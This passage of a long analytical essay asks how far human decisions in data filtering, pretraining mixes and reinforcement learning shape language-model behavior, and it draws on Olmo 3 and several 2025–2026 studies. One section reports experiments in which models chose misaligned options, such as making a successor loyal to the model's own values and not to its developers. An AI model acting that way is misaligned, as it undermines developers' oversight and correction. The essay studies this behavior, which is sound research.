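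Seaver's essay predates this argument but suggests a reply. Developers are more like animal breeders than like natural selection, which has no goal and cannot review a result and start again. Developers choose the data and the reward, inspect the resulting model and train another. Even in the flattery example, somebody decided to use people's approval as a training signal. A reader told only that the flattery "grew" may not think to ask who made that decision, or what else the company could have rewarded.

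Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, has mixed feelings about the metaphor. It allows for human involvement, since a gardener chooses the soil, seeds and water without directly controlling how the plant grows. Engineers likewise set the training data, objective, architecture and starting weights, but they typically don't control the mechanisms that a model develops. Trott objects, however, that the metaphor doesn't explain what engineers fail to understand, or why. Trott imagines people training a machine of cogs and levers to emit certain patterns of exhaust, and discovering that it has also learned to drive. Although they built the machine and chose the target, they would still have to investigate which cogs do the steering.

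The two sides disagree about less than the slogans suggest:

| Claim | Seaver | Yudkowsky and Soares | Trott |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Asserts it | Accept it | Accepts it |
| Dependence | Asserts it | Accept it | Accepts it |
| Specificity | Asserts it in general terms | Link behavior to rewards, but not to what designers wanted | Doubts it for abilities nobody trained for |
| Correction | Asserts it, with some difficulty allowed | Deny that developers could do it reliably for a superintelligence | Takes no position |
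| No remainder | Implies it | Deny it | Denies it |

On specificity, Yudkowsky and Soares trace a model's flattery to the reward for it, matching a behavior to a decision much as an ethnographer might. They disagree with Seaver about whether the behavior also reflects the views of the people who made the decision, since the model could learn flattery even if nobody at the company liked it.

One defense of the no-remainder claim is that people supplied the code, the data and the seed, which together determine the trained model, apart from small variations in the hardware. But these can determine an outcome without explaining it. In the toy example, the bank's records fully determine why a particular applicant was refused, but someone who wanted the reason would still have to examine the trained model. For a language model, moreover, most of what people supplied is text by writers who were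 not deciding anything about the model. If those writers count as the humans in question, Ogle's version of the phrase can be defended, but Seaver's has to be abandoned.

### Is the presence claim trivial?

People also made decisions at every stage of building toasters and bridges. The advice to look for a bigger loop makes the presence claim even harder to refute, because a large enough loop around any machine will contain whoever built it. If no observation could count against the claim, we learn nothing from it about machine learning in particular. Seaver more or less concedes this, writing that his argument is not new and that anthropologists have long redescribed technical systems as social ones.

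An obvious truth can be worth repeating to people who talk as if it were false. Seaver had in mind both critics of algorithms and promoters who call their systems autonomous. The better defense is that ethnographers discovered much more than the existence of human decisions. Nobody could have known without fieldwork that CarCorp would settle on a cutoff of 500, or MultiCo on 40 top performers. These findings are interesting largely because the decisions determined what the models were supposed to learn. The cutoff of 500, for example, affected who counted as a good lead.

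The words "at every stage" also give the presence claim some content. The claim would be false of a system if another model had chosen the training data or written the tests and nobody had reviewed them, even though people had started the process.

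## What would justify carrying the finding over to frontier training?

Jaton and a group of machine learning researchers have each published an argument that extends the ethnographers' finding to generative AI. Jaton's argument is about ground truths, and the researchers' argument uses a cake analogy. Neither is based on fieldwork at a frontier lab.

### Jaton's argument from ground truths

In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Jaton concedes an important difference. Supervised learning uses labels for both training and testing, but in the self-supervised learning behind most generative AI, he writes, output targets are "used only to evaluate new algorithms". He still concludes that generative AI is "thoroughly dependent on ground truths". His reasoning seems to be:

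1. People construct ground-truth datasets deliberately, so each one is limited and somewhat arbitrary, and bears the cultural fingerprints of the team that made it.
2. Developers of a self-supervised model still need a ground truth to evaluate it.
3. Most generative products also include algorithms that learned from labels.
4. Generative AI therefore depends on ground truths, and bears the fingerprints too.

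Generative AI does depend on ground truths in this sense, but the dependence may be weak. People use an evaluation set to choose between versions of a model, not to adjust its weights. If a lab trains 64 candidate models and keeps the one that scores best on its test set, the test set contributes at most $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits of information, whereas CarCorp's roughly 100,000 two-way labels could in principle have carried 100,000 bits. The choice can be important, since it may determine whether the company releases a model that flatters people, but it is limited to models that were produced without the test set. Labs also make such choices repeatedly, and evaluation can influence the training data, because a team that wants a higher score on a math test will probably look for more math text. But the influence takes the form of a preference like "better at math", which every competing lab may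 share.

Jaton's example of a mixed system is an image generator, which he says combines self-supervised diffusion with supervised noise reduction. The example is odd because in a standard diffusion model, software adds noise to a picture and the network learns to predict that noise, so the right answer comes from a program, not an annotator. Fine-tuning examples and preference pairs would illustrate a mixed system better, although other models supplied most of them for Olmo 3.

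The step to fingerprints is the weakest. A fingerprint identifies the person who left it, so Jaton needs the specificity claim, but he has argued only for dependence. It is also unclear whose fingerprints they would be, since people outside the lab wrote most of the text that a model learns to predict. Jaton adds that algorithms mostly retrieve what people have already supplied and defined. That describes the rectangles on Liu's photographs well, but it fits poorly with outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own intermediate steps.

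### The argument from cake

In 2016 the computer scientist Yann LeCun said that if intelligence is a cake, unsupervised learning is the bulk of it, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. He meant that most learning needs no labels. Mundt, Ovalle and colleagues (2025), in *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it*, extend the analogy to the ingredients, the recipe, the baking, the tasting and the selling. People make decisions at every stage. They choose where the data comes from and how to mix it. They mostly choose the same kind of network, partly because the standard software suits it. They also decide what counts as good performance and whom the product is for.

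Some of these choices are hidden in the mathematics. The usual measure of error is an average,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_n(\theta),$$

which gives each of the $N$ examples the same weight. A model can therefore do badly on a small group of people and still score well. Few engineers would describe using an average as a decision about that group, but somebody could have used a different measure.

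This is a better argument than Jaton's for the presence claim, because it covers the parts of training that have no labels. Mundt and colleagues also give examples in which a decision had a visible effect. When Google tried to make the people in Gemini's images more diverse, the system produced racially diverse soldiers of Nazi Germany's Wehrmacht. An observer can match that behavior to a decision and even to the values behind it, although nobody intended the result. The link is less clear in their other example. Commentators have attributed ChatGPT's overuse of "delve" to the word's popularity in Nigeria, presumably by way of African workers who annotated data. If they are right, the overuse was an unintended effect of a company's choice of where to hire.

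The paper is much less helpful for the rest of Seaver's phrase. It concedes that few experts, if any, understand what happens when different kinds of data are mixed, and that adding more languages to make models less English-centered has achieved fairly little. It also argues that nobody can take data out of a model once it has been trained. Retraining costs millions of dollars, and later adjustments mostly change a model's style. The point about style concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. The film-quote experiment by Clay and colleagues suggests that it fits outcome-based reinforcement learning less well.

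Both arguments identify places where people could affect a frontier model. The ethnographers went further, at least in some cases, and found that a decision and the reasons people gave for it helped to explain what the system did. Applying that finding to labs they never visited requires a further argument, and social scientists and philosophers have long disagreed about what kind.

### Generalizing from a few cases

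Small (2009), in *How many cases do I need?*, thinks it is wrong to ask whether a handful of cases is typical. He imagines asking an American woman of average age, education and income whether Turkey should join the European Union. Another 200 hours of interviews with her would not reveal what Americans think. Similarly, no amount of time at CarCorp would have made it representative of companies that build AI.

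Small thinks a single case can also show that a process exists and suggest a hypothesis worth testing. Following the anthropologist Clyde Mitchell, he judges hypotheses by their logic. "All entities of type A will exhibit characteristic Z" is a bad hypothesis if the only reason to believe it is that one A did. A good one has the form "when X occurs, whether Y will follow depends on W". In his example, whether neighbors organize after a crime depends on how attached they are to the neighborhood.

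The supervised fieldwork supports the hypothesis that whether anyone can match a human decision in training to a particular behavior depends on how directly the decision sets the output. This is a better kind of hypothesis than "All AI systems reflect their makers' culture." Small would test it by looking for further cases, some similar and some that should differ if the hypothesis is right. A second car-loan project would be a similar case. A frontier lab should differ, so studying one would be more informative.

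In *The Extended Case Method*, Burawoy uses a case to rebuild a theory, so he doesn't worry about whether it is typical either. He began studying Zambia's copper mines in 1968 while working in their personnel research unit. Official figures showed Zambians replacing white managers, but Burawoy found that when a Zambian became a mine captain, the white predecessor often moved to a newly created post above him and kept many of the old powers. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner already had a theory of how one manager succeeds another, based on a gypsum plant. Burawoy extended it by separating natural successions from forced ones. He recommends starting with a theory one likes and looking for a case that contradicts it.

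Jaton's theory is that people define the outputs and the algorithm retrieves them. Frontier training looks like an excellent case for finding where that theory fails. Burawoy would also trace how the cases affect one another instead of treating them separately. For example, Engdahl's computer vision lab had to work around the weaknesses of CLIP, which another organization had trained.

Small's objection is that a better theory is not the same as knowledge of sites nobody has studied. Suppose theory predicts that small nonprofits die without a stable funder, and a researcher finds one that has lasted ten years without one. Studying it may improve the theory, but gives little reason to expect the next such nonprofit to survive. Sociologists have not settled how far theoretical and empirical generalization can be separated. Pacewicz (2022), in *What Can You Do With a Single Case?*, calls the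 distinction untenable, while *Which Cases Do I Need?*, a later review, distinguishes conceptual from empirical generalizability. Seaver's essay makes the two harder to separate, because "no such thing as an algorithmic decision" is both a theory about how to look at algorithms and a statement about every algorithm.

A more cautious tradition comes from research on education. Guba (1981), in *Criteria for Assessing the Trustworthiness of Naturalistic Inquiries*, rejects generalizations that hold everywhere in favor of working hypotheses, which may transfer from one setting to another if the two fit. Lincoln and Guba (1988), in *Criteria for Assessing Naturalistic Inquiries as Reports*, require the second setting to be sufficiently like the first on the factors that the original study found significant. The researcher supplies a "thick description", which makes clear what events meant to the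 people involved, and the reader judges the fit. On this view, a reader who works at a frontier lab may be better placed than CarCorp's ethnographer to judge whether the findings carry over.

But Guba wants a thick description of both settings, and hardly any exists for frontier labs. He also advises an empirical test even when the two settings look alike. He accepts the psychologist Lee Cronbach's point that generalizations decay until they are "more history than science", so the need for a test grows with time. Jaton began his fieldwork in 2013, and most of the other studies of supervised systems date from before ChatGPT.

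### The extrapolator's circle

Guba's advice faces an objection. To show that a frontier lab resembles CarCorp in the ways that matter, a researcher would need to know how decisions at the lab affect its models, and anyone who knew that would not need the CarCorp study. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Trott reviews the book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, with research on language models in mind.

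One way to avoid the circle is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise, which Steel calls simple induction. Trott points out that this makes an extrapolation easier to justify the less anyone knows about the two cases. It also doesn't help here, because the obvious differences between labelling and next-token prediction are a reason to think otherwise.

Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. A researcher works out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the case that can be studied, then compares the other case only at the steps where a difference is likely and would matter. His main example is aflatoxin, a mold poison that causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People who had eaten it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too, and an experiment on people would have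 been unethical. So scientists compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. On this evidence, the rat was the better guide to humans, and scientists did not need to trace the whole process in a living person to conclude this.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains why a partial comparison can be enough. Some stages are bottlenecks, which any effect must pass through. If a change at the start of the process still shows up at the last bottleneck before the outcome, then either the earlier stages are alike in both cases or their differences don't matter. A rough version of the process for AI is

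$$\text{decision} \to \text{training signal} \to \text{trained model} \to \text{behavior}.$$

A training decision affects the finished product only through the trained model. Google's block on the word "gorilla" bypassed the model because it acted on the product directly. An ethnographer in a meeting sees the start of this chain, where people make the decision. That explained a lot at CarCorp, because the decision to use a cutoff of 500 set the labels directly. At a frontier lab, the same ethnographer might get an excellent account of why a team chose a reward and still not know whether the choice changed the model.

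Comparing two models that differ in one decision would show this, but it would also bring back the circle, because anyone who has run that comparison has learned the effect directly and no longer needs the car-loan project. Partial evidence is more realistic. The aflatoxin researchers used human cells in a dish, and a small open model such as Olmo 3 could play a similar role for frontier models, though the effect may change with scale. Readers can check the presence claim without extrapolating for any lab that publishes its methods in full.

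Steel's method has limits. Khosrowi notes that the philosopher Julian Reiss doubts whether the aflatoxin research escaped the circle, and that Steel himself expects social mechanisms to be harder to observe than chemical ones. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* calls Steel's method the best analysis of extrapolation so far, but suggests that some extrapolations may work without it.

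Khosrowi's own criticism depends on whether the effect has already happened. In the aflatoxin case, scientists knew that people had been exposed and had developed cancer, and wanted to know whether the exposure had caused the cancer. Policymakers usually have the harder problem of predicting an effect that hasn't happened yet. Before anyone has handed out mosquito nets in a region, no statistics from that region can show whether people will hang them over their beds or fish with them. Explaining an existing frontier model is more like the aflatoxin case, because both the training decisions and the model's behavior can be examined, while predicting the results of next year's training decisions is more like predicting how people will use the nets.

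For cases like the nets, Khosrowi suggests asking the people involved. They may well know that they would use a net for fishing, but they are much less likely to know how a deworming program would affect their children's grades. Similarly, lab employees could probably say which dataset they would have chosen if a test score had fallen, but they could not be relied on to say how the model would then have behaved. Khosrowi also warns that people may be overconfident or have reasons to mislead, and both can be true of employees of a company with a product to sell.

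### Four points to compare

Steel's method requires deciding where supervised and frontier training are likely to differ in ways that would change the answer. The fieldwork suggests four such differences, each involving a feature of the supervised sites. Together, these features largely explain why decisions there were so easy to see and to connect with results.

- **Who sets the target?** At the supervised sites, the team usually did. In frontier training the target may be a sentence by a stranger, a test written by an engineer or a grade from another model. The specificity claim depends heavily on this, since a decision about one output is much easier to match to a behavior than a decision about how to score thousands of attempts.
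- **How long is the feedback loop?** People who get quick feedback, as Brad did at Whisper, can learn what a choice does and then make it for that reason. If the result comes months later, mixed with the results of many other choices, they may be guessing. Cheap trial runs could shorten the loop, provided that they predict the full run. The correction claim depends on this as well.
- **How many people and vendors are involved?** "The makers' views" means something fairly definite for three researchers in a cafeteria. It means less if a lab buys its tasks from several companies, each with its own contractors. The difference is one of degree, since MultiCo's hiring system also came from a vendor.
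- **Do decisions leave a record?** A large training run needs written settings, so some decisions at a frontier lab may leave a better record than the data cleaning at DeepNetwork did. But a settings file gives the value somebody chose, and seldom the argument that led to it.

Model size and computing cost are not on the list, although they are the most obvious differences between CarCorp's classifier and a frontier model. Size alone does not make a model less dependent on its makers' decisions. Cost matters when it affects one of the four points, for example when a run is too expensive for anyone to repeat with one decision changed.

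## Where do human decisions enter web-scale pretraining, and how much do they change behavior?

Before pretraining, a lab has to turn a web crawl into a corpus by applying a long series of rules about what to keep and how much of it.

Frontier labs mostly don't publish these rules. *OLMo* (2024), the report on a predecessor of Olmo 3, noted that developers often withheld their pretraining data even when they released the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) listed several frontier developers that had mentioned filtering harmful text out of their corpora without giving precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the result. Olmo 3, which is fully documented, therefore has to stand in for their models again.

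### From the crawl to the corpus

**Crawl and text extraction.** For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, the last from December 2024. To separate each page's text from its menus and code, they chose the program used by DataComp-LM, a 2024 project for comparing training data. Teams in that project select data from a shared pool of 240 trillion tokens and train a standard model on their selection, so differences in score reflect the data. The project's own selection became a template for others, and Ettinger and colleagues also copied much of its cleaning.

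**Cleaning and language.** The team removed spam, adult sites, very short or very long pages, and pages full of symbols or repeated text. They then used a classifier to identify each page's language and kept only the English pages. Together, these steps removed 84.6% of the documents. The English rule probably accounts for much of that. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied an English filter alone to a sample of Common Crawl, and only 28.2% of the text remained. Keeping only English seems to be more a choice about whom the model is for than a technical one.

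**Deduplication.** Exact copies made up 67% of what was left. After the team also removed near-copies and repeated passages, 9.7 billion documents remained. Pages that many sites have copied tend to be a little better than average, so deleting the copies throws away some information about quality. The team accepted this because it wanted to decide for itself later which documents the model would see several times.

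**Quality filtering.** "Quality" needs a definition here, much as it did at CarCorp. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method. Somebody picks a reference set of good documents and trains a small classifier to tell them apart from ordinary web pages. The classifier scores every page $d$, and the team keeps $d$ if

$$\hat{P}(\text{reference set} \mid d) \ge \tau,$$

where a lower cut-off $\tau$ keeps more of the web.

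The reference set for Olmo 3 combined ELI5, a collection of questions and simple explanations from Reddit, with three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. Two of the four collections came from DataComp-LM's recipe. In effect, a page gets a high score if it reads like a helpful answer. The team then sorted the pages on each of 24 topics into 20 quality levels, dropped the lowest levels and repeated the highest up to seven times.

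**Mixture weights.** The team still had to decide how much science, politics or Python code to include. It trained many tiny models, each on different proportions, and tested them all. From the results it fitted a formula for each test task $t$ that predicts how a model trained on proportions $w$ will do. It then looked for the proportions with the best predicted average:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{b}_t(w)$$

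Here $\hat{b}_t$ is the predicted number of bits per byte the model needs to encode the right answers, so lower is better. A limit on repetition kept the formula from allocating more text to a topic than existed.

The resulting mix contained far more science, math and software than the web does. People set these shares only indirectly, by choosing the tests. When the team gave more weight to question answering, math or coding, the procedure returned a different mix. Jaton's argument that generative AI depends on the datasets people use to evaluate it has more force here than as a general claim, because the tests determined the proportions of the training data.

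**Rewriting and late-stage data.** Olmo 3's pretraining ended with a stage called midtraining, which used 100 billion tokens of more selective text, much of it written or rewritten by other models. The team considered 25 sources of math text, ran 80 short trials and kept five of the sources. One strong candidate, SwallowMath, came with license restrictions because Meta's Llama models had generated it, so the team made its own version with Alibaba's Qwen 3. In the trials, the original raised scores on a math benchmark by 16.0 points and the replacement by 18.5. A similar replacement for a set of Python code did worse than the original, with a gain of 5.0 points instead of 10.3. A decision like this would interest an ethnographer because the reason for it was legal and its effect on the model was partly accidental.

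Olmo 3's final pretraining mix contained 3.15 billion distinct web documents, about one in 80 of those in the crawl. Human decisions clearly entered its pretraining, although many of them were to do what an earlier project had done.

### Changing one decision at a time

Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days, so the team could hardly rerun it for every choice. Evidence about the effects of such choices comes mainly from smaller models and from the last stage of training, which takes little enough compute to repeat.

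Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining with two deliberately lopsided mixes. One left out math, code and worked reasoning in favor of web pages, questions and instructions. The other left out the questions and instructions in favor of math, code and reasoning. The scores were:

| Midtraining mix | Math | Code | Multiple choice outside science | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, questions and instructions | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
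| Math, code and reasoning | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

This dependence is fairly orderly. Anyone could have guessed that leaving out math data would lower the math score, but not that the score would halve.

The result of another trial was much harder to predict. Chat data contains special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. When the team left these markers in the midtraining text, the model began producing them in its own answers, and its score on a test of school math fell from 49.43 to 0. When the team used ordinary text for the same layout, the score was 46.02. The score fell to 0 mainly because the grading program could no longer find the answers, not because the model had forgotten its arithmetic. The team could trace this large effect to a formatting decision because it had trained otherwise similar models with and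 without the markers.

*LLMs on the Line* (2025) provides more general evidence that data matters. It examines how a model's error on one body of text relates to its error on another as models grow. This relationship shifted substantially with changes to the pretraining data but hardly at all with changes to the architecture.

Mohri and colleagues have the best evidence on the other side. They made five filtered versions of a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl. The loosest filter kept about half of the text, and the strictest, DataComp-LM's full recipe, kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text many times to find the best result each dataset could give. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, it looked as though the unfiltered text would never catch up with four of the five filtered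 versions. But from 330 million parameters upward, the unfiltered text beat all five after enough training.

They then degraded the data by adding documents with their words in random order. Given enough training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with most amounts of this scrambled text than with none. Presumably a large model can learn from "France" and "Paris" appearing in the same scrambled document, and can tell such documents apart from normal prose.

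If this holds at scale, careful work on quality filters could matter less as computing power grows, which would be a serious problem for the dependence claim. But that point seems far off. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for the whole 240-trillion-token pool, using no filter may become the best choice at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. The larger Olmo 3 model used about $10^{24}$, a millionth of that, by a standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token. Mohri and colleagues also measured mainly how well the models predicted three collections of text. Two models can predict text equally well on average and still differ in what they know about viruses or how they treat users.

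### Removing a subject

O'Brien and colleagues tested a filter with a much narrower purpose, which was to produce models that knew little about the biology behind biological weapons. They used a language model to collect key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then deleted every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. Many of these were surely harmless, since the team preferred to delete too much rather than too little.

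They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology when the test gave no answer options to compare. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The filtering also remained largely effective when the researchers trained the filtered models on the missing material for up to 10,000 further steps.

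This pretraining experiment comes closest to what the ethnographers saw at CarCorp. People made a decision for a stated reason, and the model changed in the way they intended. It probably helped that the rule named a subject and the behavior being measured was knowledge of that subject. But when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as readily as the others. The researchers also trained models on deliberately false biology, expecting it to confuse them further, but this often raised their scores on hazardous biology.

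### Adding stories about AI

Connecting a model's behavior to particular documents is harder. The web contains a lot of writing about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how models might deceive their developers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models learn from this writing how an AI is supposed to behave.

Researchers pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in their training text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems facing high-stakes choices behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and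 gave it thousands of scenarios with two options. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values.

The synthetic documents covered scenarios from one set of questions, based on articles, but not those from a second set, based on textbooks. The models chose the misaligned option this often:

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
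|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence for an effect from the good examples is strong, since the effect also appeared on questions with no matching documents. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so 45% and 51% may both come from models with no consistent preference, and on the textbook questions the bad examples made no difference. The team trained each version only once, using roughly 20,000 GPU-hours, so it could not measure how much the results would vary with the random seed.

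All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the good examples. The decision over what to put in 1% of the corpus therefore still affected behavior after post-training, the stage usually credited with shaping it. Surprisingly, the model trained with the bad stories was better aligned after post-training than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. The relationship between the stories and the model's behavior is sensitive in Woodward's sense, because the stories' effect depended on the later training.

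Researchers also disagree about when such text has to be added. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples in the last 1% of training before post-training. The rate of misaligned choices was then 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the examples were included throughout. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that timing mattered a great deal for which values a model ranked highest. They wrote a list of values and had a language model add short first-person comments reflecting those values to about 10% of the training documents. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the comments from the beginning ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. When the same comments were added only near the end, the model ranked learning and creativity highest, as did a model trained without them. However, adding the comments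 late was enough for resisting attempts to trick the model into harmful answers.

The two experiments used different texts, models and questions, so any of these could explain the disagreement. Minder and colleagues also found that the gains shrank if post-training didn't match the character that pretraining had introduced. A lab that added such text could expect some effect, but would have to train a model to learn how large it was.

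In these experiments the researchers knew which documents to suspect because they had added them, but ordinarily nobody knows. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on stories about human characters can pass the characters' traits on to the assistant, including arbitrary habits such as mentioning bees, so the relevant text need not be about AI. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), models form internal representations of character traits early in pretraining and keep them through later training, but researchers have not yet established which parts of the data produce them. The specificity claim is therefore untested for most of a model's behavior, even when the entire corpus is public.

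### Why do models from different labs give similar answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that models from different teams gave similar answers, though one might expect them to differ if a team's decisions had a large effect on its model. The study put 100 open-ended questions to each of 25 models, 50 times each. It measured similarity with a program that converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with related meanings get similar lists. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Most models described time as a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

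Random pairs are a poor comparison, though, because two answers about iPhone cases will resemble each other whoever writes them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the original work's threshold for convergence. Pairs in the original data passed that threshold two to three times as often, so part of the effect remained. The river still appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models, but nobody has collected a matching set of answers from people, who may well use it almost as often.

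The measure also hides a lot. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures. For each measure they computed

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}},$$

where $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the average distance between answers from different models, $D_{\text{intra}}$ the distance between repeated answers from one model, and $D_{\text{random}}$ the distance between random pairs. If $N$ is 1, two models differ no more than one model differs from itself. If it is 0, they are as far apart as random pairs. For overall meaning $N$ was 0.905, but for shared wording it was 0.341 and for the way answers open it was 0.115. Between 2024 and 2026, models from five families grew further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. Labs seem to end up with models that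 say similar things in their own house styles.

The models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer, particularly if both are accurate overall or come from the same developer.

Labs do not make their design choices independently. Olmo 3's team borrowed much of its data recipe from DataComp-LM and many of its fine-tuning examples from other companies' models. Researchers also change employers and read one another's papers. If two labs make the same decision, the dependence claim predicts similar models, so these findings do not show that designers' choices hardly matter or that any large model trained on the web will turn out much the same.

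The web is another shared cause of agreement between models. People compared time to a river long before anyone built a corpus, and every lab's crawl will contain the comparison. Some agreement must also come from the world, since accurate models should agree about the boiling point of water. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which looks for common structure inside different models, acknowledges that nobody can get fully independent training data at this scale. It describes separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world as an open question.

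Some of the similarity comes from post-training rather than pretraining. Qiu and colleagues followed Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, an earlier project by some of the same people, through post-training. The distance in meaning between the models' answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training.

Similar models are therefore weak evidence that behavior doesn't depend on human decisions, but better evidence that it doesn't depend on decisions specific to one team. If teams in California and Hangzhou have different aims and backgrounds but their models all respond with the river, then nothing peculiar to either team can explain that response. An ethnographer inside one lab could easily miss this and attribute a behavior to the local culture when every other lab's model shares it.

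### Deciding by rule, and writing without deciding

Somebody looked at every picture in the photograph dataset that Liu's team built, whereas people who build a pretraining corpus read samples and write rules. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, wanted to remove private information from a collection of PDFs. Deleting every document that contained a name would have made no sense, because a conference paper and a bank statement can contain the same name and employer. They decided instead to exclude types of document that were not meant for the public. Human annotators helped identify these types, and a language model then applied the distinction to millions of files. The team made a moral judgment and could give a reason for it, although people did not read each excluded document.

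People decide by rule in both pretraining and the supervised cases. CarCorp's analysts, for example, chose a cutoff of 500 without examining each applicant. But a rule for judging text can end up far from what its makers meant. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection from 2024, is supposed to contain educational web pages. People wrote the criteria, a Llama model used them to score some pages from 0 to 5, and a much smaller model learned to imitate those scores so that it could score the rest of the web.

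In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had another model rewrite 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The new style alone turned a rejection into an acceptance for roughly 7% of the pages. When people applied the original criteria to 100 pages, their scores averaged 0.77 points below Llama's. The researchers chose those pages from the ones that rewriting affected most, so the typical gap may be smaller. But it seems clear that the finished corpus reflects a preference for encyclopedic prose that nobody wrote into the criteria.

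A filter can have a social bias in the same way. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues concluded that a widely used quality filter favored text by a narrow and powerful part of society. They call this preference a language ideology. The term fits the filter's effects, but the engineers may not have held that ideology and may simply have picked a convenient set of well-edited documents. An ethnographer could find out by asking them, and this is one of the few questions about pretraining that fieldwork could settle better than an experiment.

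That leaves the millions of people who wrote the text, who make a model human in Ogle's sense but not in Seaver's. Their writing does affect the model, as Tice and colleagues found when they removed discussion of AI. But the effect comes from a large body of writing that nobody planned as a whole, and the model would almost certainly have behaved the same if one novelist who wrote about a murderous computer had written a romance instead.

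CarCorp's analysts, by contrast, chose the cutoff based on what the system should do, and could have changed it if they disliked the result. By that standard, writing web text supplies language for a model to learn from, but it isn't a human choice in the ethnographers' sense.

Some writers can reasonably be counted among a model's designers because they are trying to change how it behaves, even if they work outside the lab that trains it. A group called Hyperstition curated hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI, which Tice and colleagues used in some of their experiments. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that malicious actors could disguise propaganda to get it past a quality filter.

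## How do people design rewards, verifiers and environments for reinforcement learning?

People who write tasks for outcome-based reinforcement learning usually want the model to get better at something in particular, whereas most of the people who wrote the web were not thinking about language models. Task writers write a prompt and a verifier and give the model an environment to act in, but they don't write the behavior itself, which develops during training.

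### From a task to a change in the weights

DeepSeek trained R1 with a method called group relative policy optimization, which most open reasoning projects have since adopted. Leaving out the safeguards that keep each update small, one round goes as follows:

1. The training program draws a task, such as a bug to fix in a piece of software.
2. The model attempts the task several times. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
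3. The verifier scores each attempt, for example with a 1 if the software then passes its tests and a 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training program compares each score with the others in the group.
5. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more likely and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely. The updated model then attempts the next tasks.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that each training update used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. R1-Zero, a version trained without worked examples, went through 10,400 updates. That is more than five million attempts, of which people can have read only a tiny fraction.

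The comparison in step 4 is a short formula. Take a group of $G$ attempts whose scores have the average $\bar{r}$ and the standard deviation $s$. An attempt with the score $r_i$ then has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}.$$

Suppose the model attempts the bug eight times and two attempts pass. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$, so

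$$A_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58.$$

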